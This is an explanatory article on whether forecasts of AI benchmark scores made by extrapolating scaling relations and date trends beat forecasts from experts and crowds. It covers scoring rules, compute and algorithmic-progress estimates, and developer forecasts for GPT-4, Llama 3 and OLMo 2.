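# Whether scaling-based forecasts of AI benchmark scores beat expert forecasts

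## The two kinds of forecast and how their accuracy is scored

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best credible score published on a benchmark by a given date. People forecast the state of the art months or years ahead in two ways. Some extrapolate from past scores or from the measured relationship between the resources used to build a model and its scores. Others ask AI researchers, or generalists who have made accurate forecasts on other subjects.

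Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is a typical question. It concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over 100 academic subjects. The answer will be the top score on the public dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, on the afternoon of 18 December. On 2 February 2026, four days before the question opened, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 38.3%.

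Fitting a curve requires past scores. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the best score at the exam's launch, in January 2025, as 8.3%, from OpenAI's o1. A straight line from there through 38.3% reaches about 64% on 18 December 2026. But scores cannot pass 100%, and they often rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches about 76%, so the choice of curve alone changes the forecast by twelve percentage points. A serious forecaster would want more than two points and would check that they come from the same test. These two may not, because Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, dates the 2,500-question version to a revision of May 2025, some months after o1 scored 8.3%.

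An expert would probably consider instead which laboratories will release a model before December, whether the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which runs the tests itself according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, will have tested it by then, and how many of the unsolved questions are hard rather than faulty. The expert might then forecast a score of around 60% and say that anything under 50% or over 75% would be surprising. The crowd on Good Judgment Open made a similar forecast a day after the question opened. It gave a 34% chance to a score between 50% and 55%, 45% to one between 55% and 65%, and 21% to one between 65% and 75%, which places its median near 59%. It gave no chance to the band that contains the S-curve's forecast of 76%.

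### Compute, dates and judgement

Curve-fitting covers two practices that writers often treat as one. A scaling relation is a fitted curve that links an input to an outcome. The input is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but it can also be the amount of data or the size of the model. The outcome may be the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. It may also be a downstream score, which is a score on a task or benchmark such as HLE.

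A relation fitted between compute and benchmark scores can suggest what a model with ten times the compute would score, but not when such a model will exist. To forecast the best score on 18 December, a forecaster also has to guess how much compute the best model will have used by then. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested several ways of forecasting benchmark scores, cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles roughly every nine months. Any error in that estimate carries over into the forecast.

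A date trend is fitted on model release dates and leaves out compute. Both HLE curves above are date trends. Pimpale and colleagues speculate that a model's release date roughly captures the combined effect of better algorithms and growing compute. Release dates are also public, whereas the developers of most frontier models no longer disclose training compute. However, a date trend cannot take into account news about the causes of progress. If chips suddenly became scarce, a forecaster using a compute trend could lower the compute estimate and predict slower progress, but the date trend's forecast would stay the same.

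The two kinds of forecast overlap. An expert may extend a chart by eye, then subtract five points because the last questions to be solved on a benchmark tend to be the hardest. That forecast is a trend extrapolation with an adjustment. Fitting a curve also takes judgement, both in choosing the curve and in choosing the data points. Since experts usually take the trend into account, comparing their forecasts with scaling-based ones tests, in large part, whether their adjustments improved accuracy.

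### Who the human forecasters are

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of AI. They may know a great deal about what laboratories are building but have no practice in estimating probabilities.

Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their strong record of accuracy. Good Judgment Inc., the company behind Good Judgment Open, recruits some of them from the site's top performers, though most joined through an earlier route. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. This is good evidence of skill at geopolitics, but it is an open question whether that skill carries over to AI benchmarks.

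Anyone can answer questions on open crowd platforms, and "the crowd" can be hundreds of people or a handful. Seven forecasters seem to have answered a question on Metaculus' *Virginia AI Security Initiative* page about the best score by 30 April 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They forecast 84.7%, and the result was 83%.

Self-selected survey respondents are a separate group, because organisers don't choose them for their knowledge or their forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one such survey of 421 people, most of whom came to it through a newsletter and posts on X. Of the respondents, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of that group had five years of it or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The term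 "experts" would overstate the respondents' experience, but they don't represent the general public either.

Judgement no longer has to come from people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on an ongoing test.

Organisers usually summarise a group's forecasts by their median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the group forecast as the median of each forecaster's own median. Suppose five people guess 45, 52, 58, 66 and 79, and the result is 60. Their errors are 15, 8, 2, 6 and 19 points, so the middle-ranked error is 8, while the group's median of 58 misses by only 2. The median's error can never be larger than the middle-ranked error. Whenever the result differs from the median, at least half of the group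 guessed either the median or a number on the far side of it from the result, and each of those guesses is at least as wrong as the median.

The group's median is not always more accurate than its typical member, though. If the result is 85, all five guesses are too low, and the median is off by 27 points, the same as the middle-ranked individual error. Taking the median cancels mistakes in opposite directions but not shared ones. People who forecast benchmarks may share mistakes because they tend to look at the same public charts.

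### What it means to beat a rival

When HLE came out, its makers wrote that it was plausible for models to exceed 50% by the end of 2025. According to Live Science, the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026. We can't say whether the forecast was wrong, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. Scoring a forecast requires at least a point estimate, and preferably a range or a full set of probabilities.

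The simplest measure is absolute error, the distance in percentage points between the point forecast and the result. It doesn't measure how sure the forecaster was. Coverage, which is how often results fall inside the forecaster's stated intervals, helps test this. Forecasters are called calibrated if, over many questions, their 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time. But coverage alone is easy to game, because an interval from 0 to 100 always contains the score.

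Proper scoring rules close that loophole. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score from any other statement than from her true belief. Their interval score adds the width of the interval to a charge for missing. For an 80% interval the charge is ten times the distance by which the result fell outside. (In general the multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the interval, here 0.2.) Gneiting and Raftery write the sum with a minus sign, as a reward; written as a penalty, lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts for the HLE question, on the supposition that the result turns out to be 64%:

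| Forecaster | Point forecast | 80% interval | Absolute error | Interval penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 59 to 62 | 3 | 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 |
| B | 57 | 48 to 66 | 7 | 18 |
| C | 58 | 20 to 95 | 6 | 75 |

A has the best point forecast, but its interval is worse than B's because it is far too narrow. C's interval contains the result but is too wide to be useful. Somebody planning around one expected number would prefer A, while somebody who had to prepare for surprises would prefer B.

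Good coverage and a narrow average width together do not guarantee a good forecast. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods whose 95% intervals all had almost exactly the right coverage. The method with the narrowest intervals on average (3.79 units) had a worse interval score than the second-narrowest (4.00 units), because its intervals shrank to nothing when uncertainty was greatest.

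For yes-or-no questions, the usual proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, the test on which AI systems have caught up. The continuous ranked probability score applies when a forecast is a full distribution over possible benchmark scores. It equals the absolute error when a forecaster gives a single number, so it can compare a bare extrapolation with a person's full distribution on the same scale.

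### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both forecasts have to address the same question. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the outcome. For example, a benchmark score of 92% can rise by at most eight points, so nearly any method that assumes scores seldom fall will look accurate.

The forecasts being compared should also be made on the same date and with the same information. While the survey that Epoch AI analysed was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. People who answered after the announcement were therefore forecasting from a higher starting score than those who answered before it. Inside knowledge also makes a comparison unfair, because an employee who has seen an unreleased model's results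 is mostly reporting them, and a curve fitted to public data can't match that accuracy.

The resolution rule determines whose measurement counts. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 that 24%, but the highest figure from Epoch AI's tests of the model was about 18.7%. Such gaps can come from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and run-time computation that testers use to get the best out of a model, or from a different choice of questions. Artificial Analysis leaves out HLE's image questions and scores models on the remaining 2,158. Its best result in late August 2026 was 55.5%, which is only a rough guide to what CAIS will show in December. The rule also determines which scores belong in the fit. The 48.4% of February came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, so whether to include it depends on whether CAIS tests that model. A straight line from the launch score through that point reaches about 81%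 in December, instead of 64%.

Both forecasts also need a baseline. The simplest is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the score will stay at today's value. For the HLE question, that is 38.3%. If the result were 64%, the no-change forecast would miss by 25.7 points. Forecaster A's error would be 88% smaller than that, and B's would be 73% smaller. Meteorologists call this proportional reduction in error a skill score. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. The no-change forecast is easy to beat on a benchmark where scores climb every few months. It is more useful on a benchmark that stalls, because forecasts that assume scores always rise will do worse than it does.

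### Backtests and registered forecasts

A backtest fits a method on data up to some past date and scores its predictions against later results. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it on the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. Backtesting is a sensible way to discard bad methods, and it gives results without a year's wait.

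A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast registered in advance because the method's designer has seen the later data, even though it isn't used to fit the method. Somebody building a forecasting method in 2025 knows that scores kept climbing through 2024 and is unlikely to propose one that would have predicted a plateau. Pimpale and colleagues also compared six methods on few data points, since only frontier models counted towards the final errors. The best result in such a comparison is partly due to luck, so the winning method's error will tend to be larger on new data than in the backtest.

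A comparison with people also requires good human forecasts made at the time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that these can't be collected later. People asked today what they would have predicted in 2023 already know what happened. AI forecasters have the same problem when their training data contain the answer. Registering a forecast avoids this by fixing the number, the method and the resolution rule before the result exists, but only if the forecaster publishes every forecast, including those that turn out to be wrong.

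Registration does not solve the problem of small samples. According to Epoch AI, scores on the survey's five benchmarks correlate quite strongly, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A single strong model can raise scores on all five, so a forecaster who was too cautious about that model will be too low on all of them. If the errors on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 with one another (an invented figure), their average would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent results. Adding respondents does not help either. In that survey, between 70% and 87% of the 80% intervals on each benchmark contained the result, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because each percentage comes from more than a hundred people forecasting the same outcome. A method with no real advantage would win five out of five independent contests by luck about once in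 32 tries, and much more often if the benchmarks were correlated.

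## How a scaling relation becomes a score forecast, and what must stay stable

To forecast a benchmark score from compute, a forecaster projects how much compute the best model will have used by the target date, works out how large a model that compute can train and on how much text, estimates the model's loss, and converts the loss into a score. Many forecasters skip the loss and fit scores to compute directly, but their forecasts still depend on most of the same assumptions.

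### From compute to loss

The projection is compound growth. If today's best model used C₀ FLOP and compute grows by a factor g each year, the best model t years from now will have used

C = C₀ × g^t

This compute pays for parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and for passing tokens of text through them. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a good approximation is

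C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training corrects the model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use this formula to estimate the compute of public models. They put Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to two trillion tokens.

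A common formula for the loss has one term for parameters and one for data:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + E

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, since no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Researchers find the constants a, b, α, β and E by training a range of models and measuring their losses. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra parameters and data reduce the loss. If α were 0.3, for example, each halving of the first term would take ten times as many parameters.

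Because the two terms shrink separately, a bigger model trained on the same text soon stops improving, so the forecaster has to project data as well as compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives annual growth rates of 2.5x for training datasets and about 5x for the compute used by the most compute-intensive models. If both figures hold for the same models, parameter counts are doubling every year.

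For any amount of compute, some split between parameters and data gives the lowest loss. At that split, the formula simplifies to L(C) = c/C^γ + E, where c and γ are new constants. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the best split calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Such a model uses more compute than necessary to reach its loss. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss.

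### From loss to score

Scores are bounded and losses aren't, so the last step needs an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(s × (A − d))

A is the model's capability and d is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope s depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, the score rises quickly once models are good enough, but it rises slowly when they range from easy to very hard.

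Ho and colleagues estimate A from a model's results on many benchmarks. A forecaster who works from the loss would replace A with the negative of the loss, since a lower loss means a better model. Ruan and colleagues write that it is still debated how predictable benchmark scores are from compute. Much of the difficulty is in the step from loss to score.

The curve also needs limits other than 0 and 100%. As Ho and colleagues point out, random guessing earns 25% on a test with four answer options, and faulty questions can hold even a perfect model below 100%. With both limits the formula becomes

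score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(s × (A − d))

Forecasters often assume values for these limits. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with its own scoring scale, where they set it at 1.67. Ruan and colleagues estimated the floor from the data, but only allowed values between 0 and 20%, and most of their fits gave 0.

To connect the curve to compute, Ho and colleagues use a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

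A = k × log(C) + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b captures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ruan and colleagues found that such lines fit closely within a family of models trained with the same recipe, using a capability measure derived from several benchmarks. When the line is put inside the S-curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the number inside σ.

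### An invented example

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 30% on a benchmark, and a second model, trained by the same methods with 10^25 FLOP, scores 50%. The benchmark's floor is 0% and its ceiling is 100%. What will the best model score in two years?

The number inside σ is the log-odds of the score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). For 30% it is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, and for 50% it is 0, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.847. If compute grows 5x a year, the best model in two years will have used 25 times as much as the second model, which is log₁₀ 25 = 1.398 tenfold steps. The log-odds then rise from 0 to 1.398 × 0.847 = 1.18, which gives a forecast score of σ(1.18), or about 77%.

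| Growth per year | Growth over two years | Tenfold steps | Log-odds | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3x | 9x | 0.954 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Compute 5x | 25x | 1.398 | 1.18 | 77% |
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 225x | 2.352 | 1.99 | 88% |

The last row shows a case where better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The forecaster then uses effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), which grows 15x a year.

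The forecast depends on the two models having used the same methods. Suppose the second model came out a year after the first and was trained with methods that were 3x more efficient. Going from 30% to 50% would then have taken 30 times the effective compute, not 10. The curve would be flatter, and the last row's forecast would drop from 88% to 79%. A forecaster who overlooked the efficiency gain would count that year of algorithmic progress twice.

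Mistakes about compute cause the largest score errors near 50%, where the curve is steepest. (Its slope is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the score.) If the best model uses twice the expected compute, a forecast of 50% will be about six points too low, while a forecast of 95% will be only about one point too low.

A different problem arises at the bottom of the curve, where tiny differences in score determine the fitted slope. If the two models had scored 1% and 2%, the same method would predict 8% after a further hundredfold increase in compute. If the second model had scored 3%, perhaps by luck on a few questions, the forecast would be 22%. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a related reason, which is that nearly all scores on those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve.

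### Six assumptions

A forecast made this way assumes that:

1. inputs (compute and data) grow as projected;
2. algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady rate;
3. the fitted relation holds beyond the range of the models behind it;
4. the curve from capability to score keeps its slope, floor and ceiling;
5. elicitation and run-time computation stay comparable, or the forecaster models how they change;
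6. the benchmark, its scoring and the publication of results do not change.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The nine-month doubling that Pimpale and colleagues cited is 2.5x a year. In the invented example, that slower rate would give 66% after two years instead of 77%.

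The narrow interval describes an average over past years, and there are reasons to expect slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5x a year. If the largest training run keeps growing 5x a year, its share of the world's AI chips has to double roughly every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so the share has some room to grow, but it can't keep doubling for many years.

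Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have also been getting longer, by 1.4x a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and the forecast in the example would fall from 77% to 72%, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

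It is hard to tell whether growth in training compute has already slowed. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026. He picked the systems himself, so the proportions may not hold in general. Still, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. Anson Ho wrote in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If he is right, the 5x average is a poor guide to the most recent models, but a forecaster would need the missing figures to check.

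### How fast algorithms are improving

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the part of the improvement that compute does not explain. Any mistake about compute, or about how much compute helps, affects the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure productivity growth.

The older benchmark figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of close to 3x a year. The 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, equivalent to 64x to 1.5x a year.

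In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues used newer models and estimated algorithmic progress at 6x a year. They first measured k, the effect of compute on capability, within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They then counted any progress at the frontier that compute could not explain as algorithmic progress. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used to measure k. LLaMA 2 implies 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x, and the range widens to between 1x and 50x when the uncertainty within each family is included. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 result was so different.

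The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a still higher figure the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes several thresholds on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability and tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached each one by a given date. The median threshold gives 16x a year, and a weighted average gives about 60x. The post's overall estimate for the next year is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

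The rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. In the comments on the full post, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. When the author removed both, the weighted average was 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted this correction but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that should hardly matter.

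MIRI's figure is also unsuited to forecasting the best score, because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on its outputs (a technique called distillation), which reduces the compute needed to catch up without necessarily raising the best score. A forecast of the best score that assumed progress of 60x a year would probably be far too optimistic.

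In a February 2026 newsletter post, Ho gives his own best guess as 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and admits the number might change from one day to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites an estimate based on changes in the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed.

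| Source | What it measures | Estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a fixed capability | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with an earlier model | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI (February 2026) | One researcher's judgement, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
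| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running a model at a fixed score | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. They overlap between 2x and about 7x, so "several times a year" seems a fair reading, but that doesn't help much when a forecaster has to choose a number. Most of the estimates also assume that all developers are equally skilled at a given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for the same capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61, so the best score on a given date depends partly on which developer has the most compute.

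The forecast also assumes steady algorithmic progress, which may depend on compute. Ho's post describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements behave like this, some measured algorithmic progress comes from applying old ideas with more compute, so a slowdown in compute growth (assumption 1) would also slow measured efficiency gains (assumption 2). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version in which capabilities eventually stop rising once compute stops growing.

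The evidence for this comes from training runs several orders of magnitude smaller than those at the frontier. Ho also thinks better training data explain much of the recent gain, and it is unclear whether the benefit of better data grows with compute in the same way.

### Forecasting from the release date

A forecaster can avoid choosing between these numbers by fitting capability to release dates. Ho and colleagues' estimates differ most between two LLaMA families, but both give about the same total growth in capability. With k from LLaMA 2 (0.20), compute growth of 5x a year adds 0.32 units of capability and better algorithms add 0.26. With k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12), compute adds only 0.19 and algorithms add 0.40. The yearly totals are nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.59, even though LLaMA 2 implies algorithmic progress of 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x.

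The agreement follows from the method, which attributes to algorithms any progress that compute doesn't explain. A trend based on release dates uses only the total rate of progress, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), far more precisely than they can estimate either part. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, predicting frontier scores directly from release dates instead of compute raised the typical error only slightly, from 11.9 to 12.5 percentage points.

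With a date trend, however, the forecaster can't see whether compute growth or algorithmic progress has changed. In the invented example, compute grows 5x a year and algorithms 3x, and a date trend fitted to that history predicts 88% in two years. If compute growth then falls to 3x, the correct forecast is 83%, but the date trend still gives 88%. If algorithmic progress speeds up to 5x at the same moment, 88% is correct, and the scores would not show that either rate had changed.

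Researchers disagree about how much compute and algorithms each contribute. Ho and colleagues' central estimates attribute about half of the yearly gain in capability to algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to compute growth at the frontier and a factor of 7.5 to shared algorithmic improvements, so algorithms account for about a fifth of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. A halt in compute growth would slow progress much more under the second estimate than under the first. A trend fitted to dates can also miss a change that comes from algorithms, as happened in late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and progress ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend.

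### The range, the curve and the test

Dates and compute figures don't help with the other four assumptions, including the one about the range of the data (assumption 3). The example uses two models ten times apart in compute, and the forecast for 225 times the compute extends more than twice that distance beyond them on a log scale. Any two-parameter curve can fit two points perfectly, so the fit can't show which shape is right. A straight line through them would give 78% after a 25-fold increase, almost the same as the S-curve's 77%, but 97% after a 225-fold increase, against the S-curve's 88%. Real fits often have little more data. Ruan and colleagues note that analyses within one model family usually have only three to five models.

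The floor and ceiling (assumption 4) affect the forecast more than one might expect. Suppose one question in ten on the invented benchmark is faulty, so that the ceiling is 90%. Refitting the curve lowers the forecast for 5x annual compute growth from 77% to 74%. If instead the benchmark is a multiple-choice test with a guessing floor of 25%, the first model's 30% was barely better than chance and the second model's improvement was a big leap, so the refitted forecast rises to 91%.

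The slope can also vary by developer. Ho and colleagues found that their single capability number underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's, perhaps because Anthropic had put more effort into coding. A forecast of the best score on a coding test may therefore be wrong just because a developer that specializes in coding takes the lead.

Elicitation (assumption 5) can matter as much as years of growth in training compute. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on a model of that name scored 62.2%. On the invented curve, a rise of that size would take about 25 times as much training compute, or two years of growth at 5x a year. Models that reason at length before they answer pose the same problem, because C excludes the compute they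 use at run time. Pimpale and colleagues left out this compute and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result. A forecaster can either fit results from one fixed setup, which gives a clean trend but not the trend in the public record, or fit the public record, where the setups keep changing.

Benchmarks get revised (assumption 6). METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and in January 2026 it replaced version 1.0 of its test with version 1.1. Costa compared seven systems measured on both and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake part of that difference for faster progress. The comparison covers only seven systems, however, and its 95% interval barely excludes a factor of 2, which would mean no distortion.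 Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Most benchmark revisions have fewer.

A forecast can be right about what AI systems can do and still miss the published score used to settle the question, if a developer keeps its strongest model private or the organisation that runs the test does not test it for two months.

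## Predicting a developer's next model from its smaller training runs

A developer forecasting its own next model has to guess less than anyone else because it knows how much compute the model will get, trains its small runs with the same methods, and tests every model the same way. It still has to assume that a relation fitted on small runs holds for a much larger one (assumption 3) and that the curve relating capability to score keeps its shape (assumption 4). These cases test those two assumptions, but they cannot show whether scaling-based forecasts beat expert forecasts, because no expert panel forecast the same quantities.

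### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. One was of GPT-4's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used none of the run's partial results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and shows it on a chart, but gives no numerical error.

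The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short Python functions. Here the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information from before training started. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI calls its forecast very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

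This is a narrower success than predicting a benchmark score. The fit could use only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, which excludes those that small models cannot do at all. The average logarithm of the pass rates also does not determine the score. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, for an average pass rate of 50%. A second model that solves each problem in 30% of its attempts has the same average logarithm, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.3, but its average pass rate is 30%. GPT-4's published score on HumanEval was 67.0%, and its technical report contains no advance forecast of that score.

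The same document includes a task on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. Hindsight Neglect came out of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and how it turned out. In the examples shown first, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question might then describe a good bet that lost. The right answer is that the bet was worth taking, but a model that has learned to go by the outcome will get it wrong. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

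### From compute to likelihood to accuracy

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and developers usually forecast scores on these in two steps. They first predict how much probability the model will assign to the text of the right answer, and then convert that probability into accuracy.

Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answer (the negative logarithm of its probability). It then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to accuracy, adding its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models and so covered more of the curve. The Llama 2 models had a different mix of training data and split text into tokens differently, so Meta assumed that neither difference affects the relationship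 between loss and accuracy.

The finished model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions. It shows no forecasts for other benchmarks and, like OpenAI, doesn't give a figure for the error.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used it to forecast how two models of the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight benchmarks, and published the errors. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets. The testers measured each model's loss on every possible answer, without showing it a list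 of options, and took the answer with the lowest loss as its choice.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
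| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (grade-school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder grade-school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The errors varied widely around the average. In the published fits, the largest ladder model scores roughly 39% on MMLU and 41% on ARC-Challenge. The 7B model scored about 49% and 62%, so a forecast of no change from the largest ladder model would have missed by about 10 and 20 points. The ladder forecast's error was less than a tenth of that on MMLU, but about half on ARC-Challenge.

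Small test sizes explain some of the larger misses. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, and at a score near 50%, chance in which questions were chosen can shift the result by about two points either way, so the errors there are not far outside the noise. Chance doesn't explain the miss on ARC-Challenge, which was more than ten points, while the same calculation gives a shift of about 1.4. There, the errors from the two forecasting steps compounded. For the 7B model, the predicted loss was off by 7.0%, and the S-curve was off by 7.6% even when given the true loss. With both steps combined, the forecast was off by 16.9% of the true score.

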